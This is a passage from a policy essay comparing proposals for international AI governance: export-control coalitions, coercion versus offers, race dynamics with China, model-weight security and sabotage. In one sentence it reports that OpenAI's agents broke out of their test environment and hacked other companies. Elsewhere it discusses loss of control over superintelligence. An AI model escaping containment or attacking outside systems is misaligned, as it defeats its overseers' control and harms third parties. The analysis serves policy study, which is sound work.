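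The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The bureau used to advise that export law didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and it had asked Congress for authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Pax Silica

The coalition that most resembles Chips for Peace is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. It had grown from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June. Taiwan has endorsed the coalition's principles through a separate arrangement.

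Pax Silica's members agree on much less than members of O'Keefe's proposed coalition would. The *Pax Silica Declaration* supports joint investment, trusted suppliers and cooperation in protecting sensitive technology. It sets no safety standards for frontier models, requires no inspections and imposes no penalty for leaving. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the initiative as more transactional than the Biden administration's efforts and less focused on restricting access to frontier AI.

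On 15 November 2026, ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called protecting sensitive technology a shared endeavour and proposed five working groups, including one on security. Taiwan and the Netherlands didn't sign, although they control the two links in the supply chain that are hardest to replace. Singapore signed, but a day later the United States released the rule that listed it as a diversion risk. The funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to provide $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

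Fedasiuk is more hopeful. He argues that countries which build on American chips, cloud services and models will find switching expensive for decades. If so, the coalition could later become a basis for common safety rules. But the United States would have to ask for such rules, and so far it has instead asked for secure supplies and help against China.

### Whether the leverage has grown

The leverage over China has probably shrunk since O'Keefe wrote. Huawei said in September that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes investor Stephen Wu as saying that Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them. They can afford this because electricity is cheap and the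 state subsidises the chips.

Control of the chip supply still provides some leverage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says that Chinese developers still train on advanced Nvidia chips despite the controls, and that smugglers wouldn't take such risks if Huawei's chips were as good. An early launch also shows little about how many chips Huawei can make. O'Keefe expected an independent Chinese chip industry to seriously weaken his plan unless China joined. That is still a forecast, but it is more plausible than it was in 2024.

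China can also retaliate. In 2024 it refined 91% of the world's rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of its sintered permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Al Bayan. Manufacturers need these materials for products from electric cars to weapons, so Chinese retaliation could make a complete chip embargo expensive for the countries that imposed it.

The United States probably has more leverage over most other countries than before. Many have built data centres around American chips, and few could develop a substitute. Under the November rule, a government that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or worse treatment in the American licensing system. This is much like the pressure O'Keefe wanted powerful members to apply, except that it punishes countries for helping China rather than for developing AI unsafely.

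Congress may soon tighten the controls on China further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress hasn't yet passed. The Chip Security Act would require ways of locating exported chips. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block some licences by joint resolution, which the president could veto. The Match Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment, may matter most in the long run. ASML still expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the allies haven't yet used all their leverage.

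## Who joins by choice and who is compelled

The United States and its allies still partly control who gets advanced chips. Using that control to get a country to accept safety rules could be force or a fair bargain, depending on what the country could otherwise have expected. The same is true of the pressure most other schemes would put on companies, researchers and governments.

### Threats and offers

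Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Most modern discussion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree.

"Worse off" needs a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a man who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how he ought to treat the slave. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counts it as a threat.

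Suppose a country buys 100,000 AI chips a year, and its suppliers say they will stop selling unless it regulates its developers. By the statistical baseline this is a threat, because sales would normally continue. Now suppose the suppliers have refused to sell for years, and say they will start if the country regulates. This is an offer, although in both cases the country gets chips only if it regulates. China has been in both positions. It could buy freely until October 2022, and it had faced three years of controls when Trump allowed conditional H200 sales in late 2025. By this test, a government can turn a threat into an offer by keeping a ban in place until it becomes normal.

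The moral baseline avoids that problem but raises the question of what countries are entitled to buy. Garnett compares two pharmacists in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018). Both refuse to hand over an urgently needed medicine until the customer pays $50. One runs a private shop and charges a fair price. The other works for a public service that must provide the medicine for free, so the $50 is a bribe. Only the second seems to coerce the customer, because that customer already had a right to the medicine. Countries don't generally have a right to one another's chips, so a supplier that refuses to sell looks more like the private pharmacist.

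Two complications make chip controls look more coercive than that, and the first is dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mentions a drug dealer who threatens to stop supplying an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The customer has no right to the drugs, but the dealer's threat is hard to call an innocent refusal to trade. A country that has built its economy on American chips is in a similar position, though suppliers would be asking it for something much more reasonable.

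Kiener describes the philosopher David Zimmerman's view that an offer can coerce if the person making it has also blocked the alternatives, like an employer who offers low wages while stopping the worker from finding another job. The United States wouldn't meet this test if it only refused to sell its own chips, but it would if it also pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML selling chipmaking machines to a willing buyer. Chips for Peace needs every important supplier to refuse to sell, so it is coercive in Zimmerman's sense unless the other suppliers want to refuse anyway.

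Coercion isn't always wrong. Some philosophers consider a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" both coercive and justified. The table below uses the statistical baseline because it is easier to find out what a country or company could do last year than to agree on what it deserved.

| Scheme | Companies | Researchers | Allied states | Outside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Merge "voluntarily"; nationalisation possible | Join by choice, but less free to leave | Join by choice | Share benefits if they give up their own projects; the US may shut projects down |
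| MAGIC | Lose the right to train frontier models | Join by choice; can't do similar work afterwards | Join by choice | Lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | Join by choice, partly from fear of nationalisation | Join by choice | Join by choice | Free to compete at first; unclear later |
| European laboratory | Join by choice | Join by choice | Join by choice | Not affected |
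| Intelsat for AGI | Compete for contracts; need permission for outside frontier training | Join by choice | Buy shares by choice | Get equity and trade if they stop frontier training; lose all AI trade if they don't |
| Belfield's partnership | Join by choice, or wait for the newest chips | Join by choice | Join by choice | Lose access to advanced chips without certified rules |
| Chips for Peace | Stay independent but must obey national rules | Keep their present employers | Accept common rules and help enforce them | Lose chips, machines and cloud services |

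### The contested cases

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the "voluntary" merger he predicts to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. If officials told a company to merge or lose its property, that would be a threat by either baseline, because the company would normally keep its property and is legally entitled to keep it or be paid for it. The threat would be weaker than it sounds, because a president would need Congress to carry it out.

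After the Cold War, the Pentagon brought about mergers among its contractors without threatening them. William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told them to expect deep and lasting cuts in military spending, which were coming whether or not any particular firm merged. Over two decades, mergers reduced the industry from more than 75 firms to five big ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). This is a poor model for The Project because AI companies have far more private customers than those contractors did, so the Pentagon can't make them merge just by spending less. The mergers also took 20 years and still left five contractors rather than one.

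Brundage thinks companies might join his proposed project to avoid nationalisation or ruinous regulation. This is coercion if an official has promised to hold off on nationalisation in return for joining, but not if the companies are only guessing at what a worried public might demand. Outsiders could find it hard to tell which is the case.

Researchers appear to be volunteers in every row of the table, and the Defense Production Act doesn't let the US president force them to work. Their choice is less free if the scheme bans frontier work everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to sign agreements not to work on similar AI after they leave. Since MAGIC would also be the only legal place to do such work, a scientist who disliked the terms would have to accept them or change fields. This is close to Zimmerman's case of the employer who blocks other jobs. Researchers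 in The Project would face the same problem if it absorbed every leading company.

Whether allied states would join by choice depends on what the United States would do without them. MacAskill compares his Intelsat plan with a purely American project, which might leave other countries with no power at all. By that comparison, 15% of the equity shared among eight allies is a generous offer. The plan looks less generous compared with today, because Britain can now host frontier training without anyone's permission and would need the project's permission under the plan. If the United States threatened to go it alone to get allies to sign, it would be threatening them with the same outcome that makes the plan look generous.

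MacAskill's proposal combines an offer to outside states with a threat. A country that stopped frontier training would receive free equity, which it has no reason to expect now, and a country that refused would lose trade it already has. Brundage is vaguer, writing that competing with his project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the project has got. His plan could therefore start with countries joining freely and still end with a ban on competing projects.

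### Why one holdout matters

The argument for force is that a project cannot remain exclusive if even one capable developer refuses to cooperate. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that probably about 30 actors worldwide could gather enough chips to train a leading model. If each of 30 developers independently had a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement for a year, the chance that all of them would keep to it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If each had a 99% chance, it would still be only about 74%.

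Force could improve these odds. Penalties could make each developer more likely to comply, and chip controls could reduce the number of developers whose compliance matters. With only five capable developers at 95% each, the chance that all comply is 77%, which is higher than with 30 developers at 99% each. Real developers' decisions wouldn't be independent, because they watch one another, but the example shows why people who want a monopoly care so much about chips. It may be easier to stop 25 developers from reaching the frontier than to persuade them all to stay away from it.

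Companies and governments both say they can't pause while others refuse to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies but also reports an exception. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July and hacked at least two other companies, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. So one company can stop alone for a while after a serious enough incident, but this doesn't show that it could sustain a long pause.

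O'Keefe's Lawfare essay treats coordination as a separate problem from regulation and sharing the benefits, because a state that did both well at home would still be exposed to what others did. Brundage's conditional contracts would help with developers who would gladly stop if everyone else did, but not with a developer who would rather be the only one to continue. Bessent's reasons for not pausing could fit either attitude. He said the United States can't pause because China won't, but also that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

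A scheme that seeks a large lead instead of a monopoly, such as Brundage's, can work even with some holdouts. That weakens the case for force, except where a model well behind the frontier could still be dangerous.

### What force might cost

Opponents of force expect it to drive away talent, provoke secret projects and deprive the scheme of legitimacy. Nobody has forced AI companies to merge, so none of these predictions has been directly tested.

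During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning, so this doesn't show how many would refuse to work for a government project. But it suggests that a project run by the Pentagon would start with some hostile staff, in a field where a few hundred people may matter most.

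On July 28, a larger group, made up of AI company employees, asked the government to do more in "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signers didn't ask for an immediate pause or a merger. SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Dario Amodei's (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A few days later the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026), who names Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

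OpenAI also supported the letter as a company. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. But almost a quarter of the first day's signers (267) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have worried about their jobs even though their bosses were also signing.

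The two letters are compatible. Many people who build AI seem willing to accept government coordination for safety but not government pressure to remove safeguards. If so, recruitment for a national project would depend heavily on its purpose and who ran it. Neither letter shows what most employees think, because the signers were self-selected.

Broader evidence of support has the same gap. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an older survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. Both groups want restraint, but they weren't choosing between a national project, a worldwide monopoly and regulated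 companies, so their views give little support to any one of them.

Compelling countries to join may well encourage secret projects, but countries that join voluntarily can cheat just as easily. The Soviet Union voluntarily signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Any of these schemes would therefore need inspection.

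Barnett and Scher rate an American national project as a high risk for war, loss of control of AI, and a lasting bad regime, and they list "breaking international norms" among its drawbacks. They rate a coordinated worldwide halt as low risk on the first two and medium on the third, and credit it with international legitimacy. They favour a halt, and their ratings partly reflect that. A halt would also need force against holdouts, but many countries would have agreed to the rules before anyone enforced them. That seems a real advantage, though a country facing that force may not be persuaded by it.

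Past export controls suggest that a coalition can keep up pressure on outsiders for decades if its members fear the same enemy, as COCOM's did until the end of the Cold War. This history gives less reason to think that members would enforce rules against one another. American policy has also been unstable. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to apply worldwide, lasted about four months before the next administration abandoned it. Other countries will be slow to change their laws to avoid a penalty that may disappear after an election.

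### Are the schemes intractable?

Critics often say that none of this will happen. What each scheme still needs is easier to check:

- The Project needs the companies to merge, or a law that takes them over, and trillions of dollars from Congress. It has none of these.
- MAGIC needs national bans and then a treaty, and in practice China's consent. It has none of these.
- Brundage's project needs commitments from companies, antitrust permission and a new kind of secure data centre. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a possible route to permission, but nobody has used it for this.
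- A European laboratory needs money and a decision by European governments. The legal form already exists, but governments have put their money into gigafactories instead.
- Intelsat for AGI needs a treaty among nine countries, funding, and at least one company willing to build for it. To hold a monopoly, it also needs China to stop frontier training. It has none of these.
- Belfield's partnership needs allied governments, companies and chipmakers to sign up, but leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase. Nobody has signed up.
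- Chips for Peace needs export controls, safety laws in each member country and common standards. Export controls exist, safety laws exist in some places, and the common standards don't exist.

Chips for Peace is therefore the proposal closest to existing, but mainly in its coercive part. Governments have learned to withhold chips, but they haven't agreed on what a country must do to qualify for them. Some of the safety rules have also been withdrawn. In 2024 Belfield could write that frontier regulation was government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain, but Trump has since revoked the American order. Individual US states have filled part of the gap by regulating companies, though state lawmakers can't negotiate with China. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to slow down together until safety research catches up, in a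 letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026).

A treaty would be harder to get than a statute. The US Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds vote, so supporters would almost certainly need votes from both parties.

China has not consented either, but it already has a dialogue on AI with the United States through which it could be asked. The American think tank IFP recommends using that dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Preparing verification commits neither side to a pause, so it is much easier to agree to than joining someone else's project.

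The companies have moved furthest toward cooperation, at least in their public statements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause. In July, OpenAI endorsed work on the tools for such a slowdown or pause. Chips for Peace could use this cooperation on pacing, but no leading company has offered to give up its models to a joint project.

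Brundage attributed the lack of support for a CERN for AI to nobody having worked out the details, which was a reasonable explanation in December 2024. Since then, the Centre for Future Generations has published a budget and a plan for governing boards, and MacAskill has published a draft treaty. No government has adopted either proposal, so working out the details may be necessary but clearly isn't enough.

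MacAskill puts more weight on what leaders believe. In Forethought's January 2026 plan, he says an international project is more likely if American leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously than if they think AI is about as important as electricity. However, he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity. Bessent's remarks are a problem for this argument, because he already talks as if the stakes were enormous and concludes that the United States must stay ahead. Leaders who came to believe in an intelligence explosion might choose a national project, or no project at all, rather than share control.

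*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for red lines instead, because they already have momentum. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Companies would indeed give up less under red lines than in a merger, since they would accept limits but remain rivals. But the Seoul commitments are voluntary, and making them binding on every developer would again require some force against holdouts.

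## Would one project slow the race and protect the models?

Supporters of a single project mainly argue that it would slow the race to AGI and protect the models from theft. Hadshar and Davidson examine both claims in a note for Forethought comparing one Western project with several. They treat the race between American companies separately from the race between the United States and China, because merging the companies' projects could ease the domestic race but intensify the international one.

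### Racing at home

A merged project would have no Western competitor, so it could slow down for safety without losing customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit but think it is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race one another. The alternative to merging might also not be today's companies but well-regulated ones, which would race less.

Competition can also improve safety, by creating incentives that a single project would lack. It gives companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference.

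So far the incentives look weak where they matter most. Brundage observed that companies rarely try to break one another's models, and customers can't judge a model that a company keeps for its own research. Good regulation is also missing. For example, Congress hasn't passed Amodei's proposed waiting period. The benefit of merging is therefore probably larger than Hadshar and Davidson thought in 2024, though a good law could provide much of it without a merger.

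### Racing with China

A bigger American lead gives the United States more time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing later, and the obvious way to speed up is to pool the companies' chips.

Pooling companies' chips may save less time than people expect. If three equal companies merged and trained one model on all their chips, it would get three times the compute. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, tripling it equals just under six months of progress (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 years). If progress is now twice as fast, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, the gain is less than three months. It might be larger in practice, because the companies would also share their algorithmic secrets and have more compute for experiments. But if the merger took six months to organise, the delay could cancel the gain.

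Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the American firm Gladstone AI, is the most detailed investigation of how such a project might work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, though most are anonymous and the published version has many redactions. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. The Harrises therefore want officials to supervise the project and monitor its security while the companies do the research.

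The project's energy use would reveal it to China from the start. China might then merge its own developers, perhaps faster than the Americans could. It might also try to slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan. A quieter method would be to delay exports of transformers, generators and other data-centre equipment, some of which only Chinese companies make.

How much a merger would change China's behaviour depends on how hard China is already trying. The Harrises doubt that China could push much harder. They point to a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure announced in early 2025, worth about $137 billion at market exchange rates. They also cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports and that local officials told headhunters to stop approaching its staff.

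*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It reports less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. It also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing.

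The evidence doesn't settle whether Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence. Data centres can also serve ordinary commercial AI, and any company might guard its best staff. But at least one Chinese executive has announced the goal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Outsiders can see several Chinese developers, some with close state attention, but no merged AGI project. China could therefore still centralise much further, and an American merger would give it a strong reason to do so.

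A merged project might also find it harder to use its lead to slow down. If Congress had spent trillions of dollars to beat China, a president would struggle to defend a six-month pause. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure of the overall effect, but their best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China.

### Fewer targets, but a bigger prize

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

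| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

The report lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. To reach SL5, a developer would have to keep its weights on a completely isolated network, inspect devices rigorously and disable most communication in the hardware. It would also have to mask the signals that chips give off as they work. The Harrises watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small model just from the power its hardware used.

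No frontier company seems to have reached SL5 yet, though the evidence is indirect because companies don't publish their security levels, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the Harrises' April 2025 report, an AI security expert estimated that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years. A company that started at once could have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, and the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates only from May 2026. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

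Security at AI companies was poor in 2025. The Harrises concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model weights. He said both flaws went unfixed for months after staff reported them.

Whether one project would be safer than several depends partly on what counts as failure. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If any theft would be a disaster, a single project is safer as long as its own risk is below 49%, even if it attracts many more attacks. If only theft of the best model matters, the single project's risk must be below 20%, and it could easily be higher if the project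 faced China's full effort.

Hadshar and Davidson similarly think a merger is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded project and would have more reason to try. China might also attack earlier, before the project had finished its defences. A project much bigger than the companies it replaced could be more exposed, because spies would have more staff and buildings to target.

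Concentration also makes sabotage more damaging. In November 2024 the Harrises toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, one of whom described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable the $2 billion site for at least six months. A simple, cheap fix would stop the easiest versions of the attack. If a saboteur hit one of several companies, the others could continue. A single project that relied on one site would have to stop or move to a less secure one, where thieves might take the weights.

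The government could instead protect several companies, or require all of them to meet the same standard so that none lost ground by spending more on security. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why this wouldn't work. The Harrises, who favour a national effort much more strongly, also want the National Security Agency to help every frontier company now. The best security argument for merging is that vetted specialists and secure equipment are scarce, and it is easier to build one SL5 data centre than three. One former intelligence hacker knew of no ultra-secure project of this size that had needed so much specialised equipment at short notice.

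None of this would fully protect the companies' methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways they could leak, some as simple as a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers methods far harder to contain than model weights, because a developer can keep its weights in one guarded place, while its methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

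Current and former researchers told the Harrises that one insight, explained in ten minutes, might let a rival train a frontier model ten times as efficiently. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, that gain equals a year of progress, about twice what three companies would gain by pooling their chips. A merger would bring all the companies' secrets together, so one well-placed spy could learn more. Dividing the knowledge among the staff would limit the damage but slow the research. Strict vetting would also shrink the staff, because many researchers were born abroad. A senior researcher estimated that they made up well over half of the researchers at his company.

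### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power and wouldn't reduce racing or improve security enough to make up for this. They are most sure of a weaker claim, that nobody should be very confident centralising is good. They also think good design matters more than whether there is one project or several.

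They list seven ways their best guess could be wrong:

- **Security:** it may be possible to protect one project but not several. The scarcity of secure data centres makes this more plausible.
- **Regulation:** the law may fail to slow competing companies. Congress's record since 2024 supports this worry.
- **China's response:** China may speed up less than the United States, perhaps because it lacks chips. Huawei's progress makes that less likely than it was.
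- **Design:** somebody may find a reliable way for a single project to share its AI and prevent a coup.
- **Other risks:** misaligned AI or the spread of catastrophic weapons may matter more than power concentration.
- **What is achievable:** a good single project may be possible when good regulation of several isn't. They think this is plausible, but point out that both depend on a competent government.
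- **Inevitability:** centralisation may be coming anyway.

The disagreement about other risks is probably the most important. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. The Harrises spoke to 12 current or former frontier researchers, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligence ranged from 10% to 80%. The estimates cover slightly different events, and 12 people is a small sample. But someone who puts the risk at 50% has good reason to accept more concentrated power in return for a long pause, provided a merger would make the pause more likely.

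### The Manhattan Trap

Hadshar and Davidson compare ways of organising development, while Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether a race to superintelligence makes sense at all. They start with two assumptions that the case for racing depends on. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. Without such an advantage, being first wouldn't be vital, and if rivals didn't understand the stakes, they wouldn't be racing.

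Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. It might use cyberattacks, or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories in the hope of avoiding all-out war. The United States could avoid such an attack only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the American project, or thought it might win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race. Hiding the project is unrealistic. And if China thought it might win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

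If winning the race would give one project a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage almost certainly requires very sudden progress. But methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail when its abilities jump, and racing leaves less time to develop new methods. The project could lose control of an AI stronger than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could use that power against their own country.

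Good security makes an attack more likely, because China has more reason to use force if it can't keep pace by stealing the project's work. But if China can steal the work, the United States gains little. Protecting the models could therefore make it harder to calm the race, though supporters promise both.

This argument is strong against anyone who fully accepts both assumptions. But an official might want a large lead without thinking it would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman reply that such an official should compete in technology generally and needn't rush to superintelligence. The reply is fair, but the advice may be hard to follow, because companies that automate their own research could reach superintelligence through ordinary competition.

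### Two ways to score the race

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but only if the other does too. Many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The difference comes from swapping two payoffs. These numbers are illustrative, and higher is better:

| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
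|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is always better by 1, so even complete trust wouldn't stop the race.

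Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint as the best outcome because they think even the winner of a race would face war, uncontrolled AI or tyranny. In their example the payoffs, in the same order, are 10, 2, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspectors could be far from perfect.

People who consider a race unavoidable usually prefer winning alone to any other outcome. Aschenbrenner is close to this view, since he wants the United States to gain a clear lead and then set the terms for everyone else. But even a leader who prefers mutual restraint will race if he thinks China is unlikely to hold back.

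In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. So they build it. If inspections or an agreement could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, they would stop. Leaders who prefer to win alone would need more than better information to stop. They would need penalties or rewards that changed the payoffs.

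### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate which kind of game two countries are in when each can either pause or race. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both countries equally. The main variable, *C*, is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of a safe win.

Take two equally capable countries, assume that the winner gets everything, and assume that the more capable side usually wins (in the model's terms, *σ* = 0.1). A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give three results:

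- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

By this calculation, leaders who believed the 15% figure and thought human extinction was ten times as bad as victory was good should stop on their own. If the result of the race is less certain (*σ* = 0.2), the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

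A large lead produces a different problem, because the leader may pause while its rival races. Suppose one country has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because racing against a paused leader raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So even if a single project gained a large lead and used it to pause, the pause might tempt China to take risks to catch up.

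The model uses one number for both the speed and the danger of racing, which is an important weakness. If racing brought the same advantage but only a 1% risk of losing control, two equal countries would need a *C* of about 38 before mutual restraint became stable. The conclusion therefore depends on leaders believing the risk is high.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits as evidence that this belief is spreading. Most of that evidence is from Western countries in 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked the American executive order they mention. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a single actor leaves out its internal politics, such as a president's interest in the next election.

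### Deterrence and sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI because each can sabotage the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that officials might otherwise accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

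In the payoff table, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. On this view, an American project racing for superintelligence would be a mistake because it would invite the threatened sabotage and give China one obvious target.

The Harrises also expect sabotage, but they want the United States to use it to get ahead. They think a national project would have to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start, because defences alone wouldn't protect the project. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that any American company close to superintelligence would provoke China anyway. If they are right that the project would need sabotage, it is hard to see how it could calm the race.

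Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive attack is likely at the moment. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack could become more likely if one side saw that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so a government might misjudge how advanced its rival's AI was. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the war that Katzke and Futerman fear is less likely, but the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on is also weaker.

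Rendall and colleagues recommend doing more research on AI safety and sharing the results with rivals. No country benefits if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Governments could share AI safety methods in a similar way, whether there is one project or several, but they would have to separate those methods from ones that also make models more capable.

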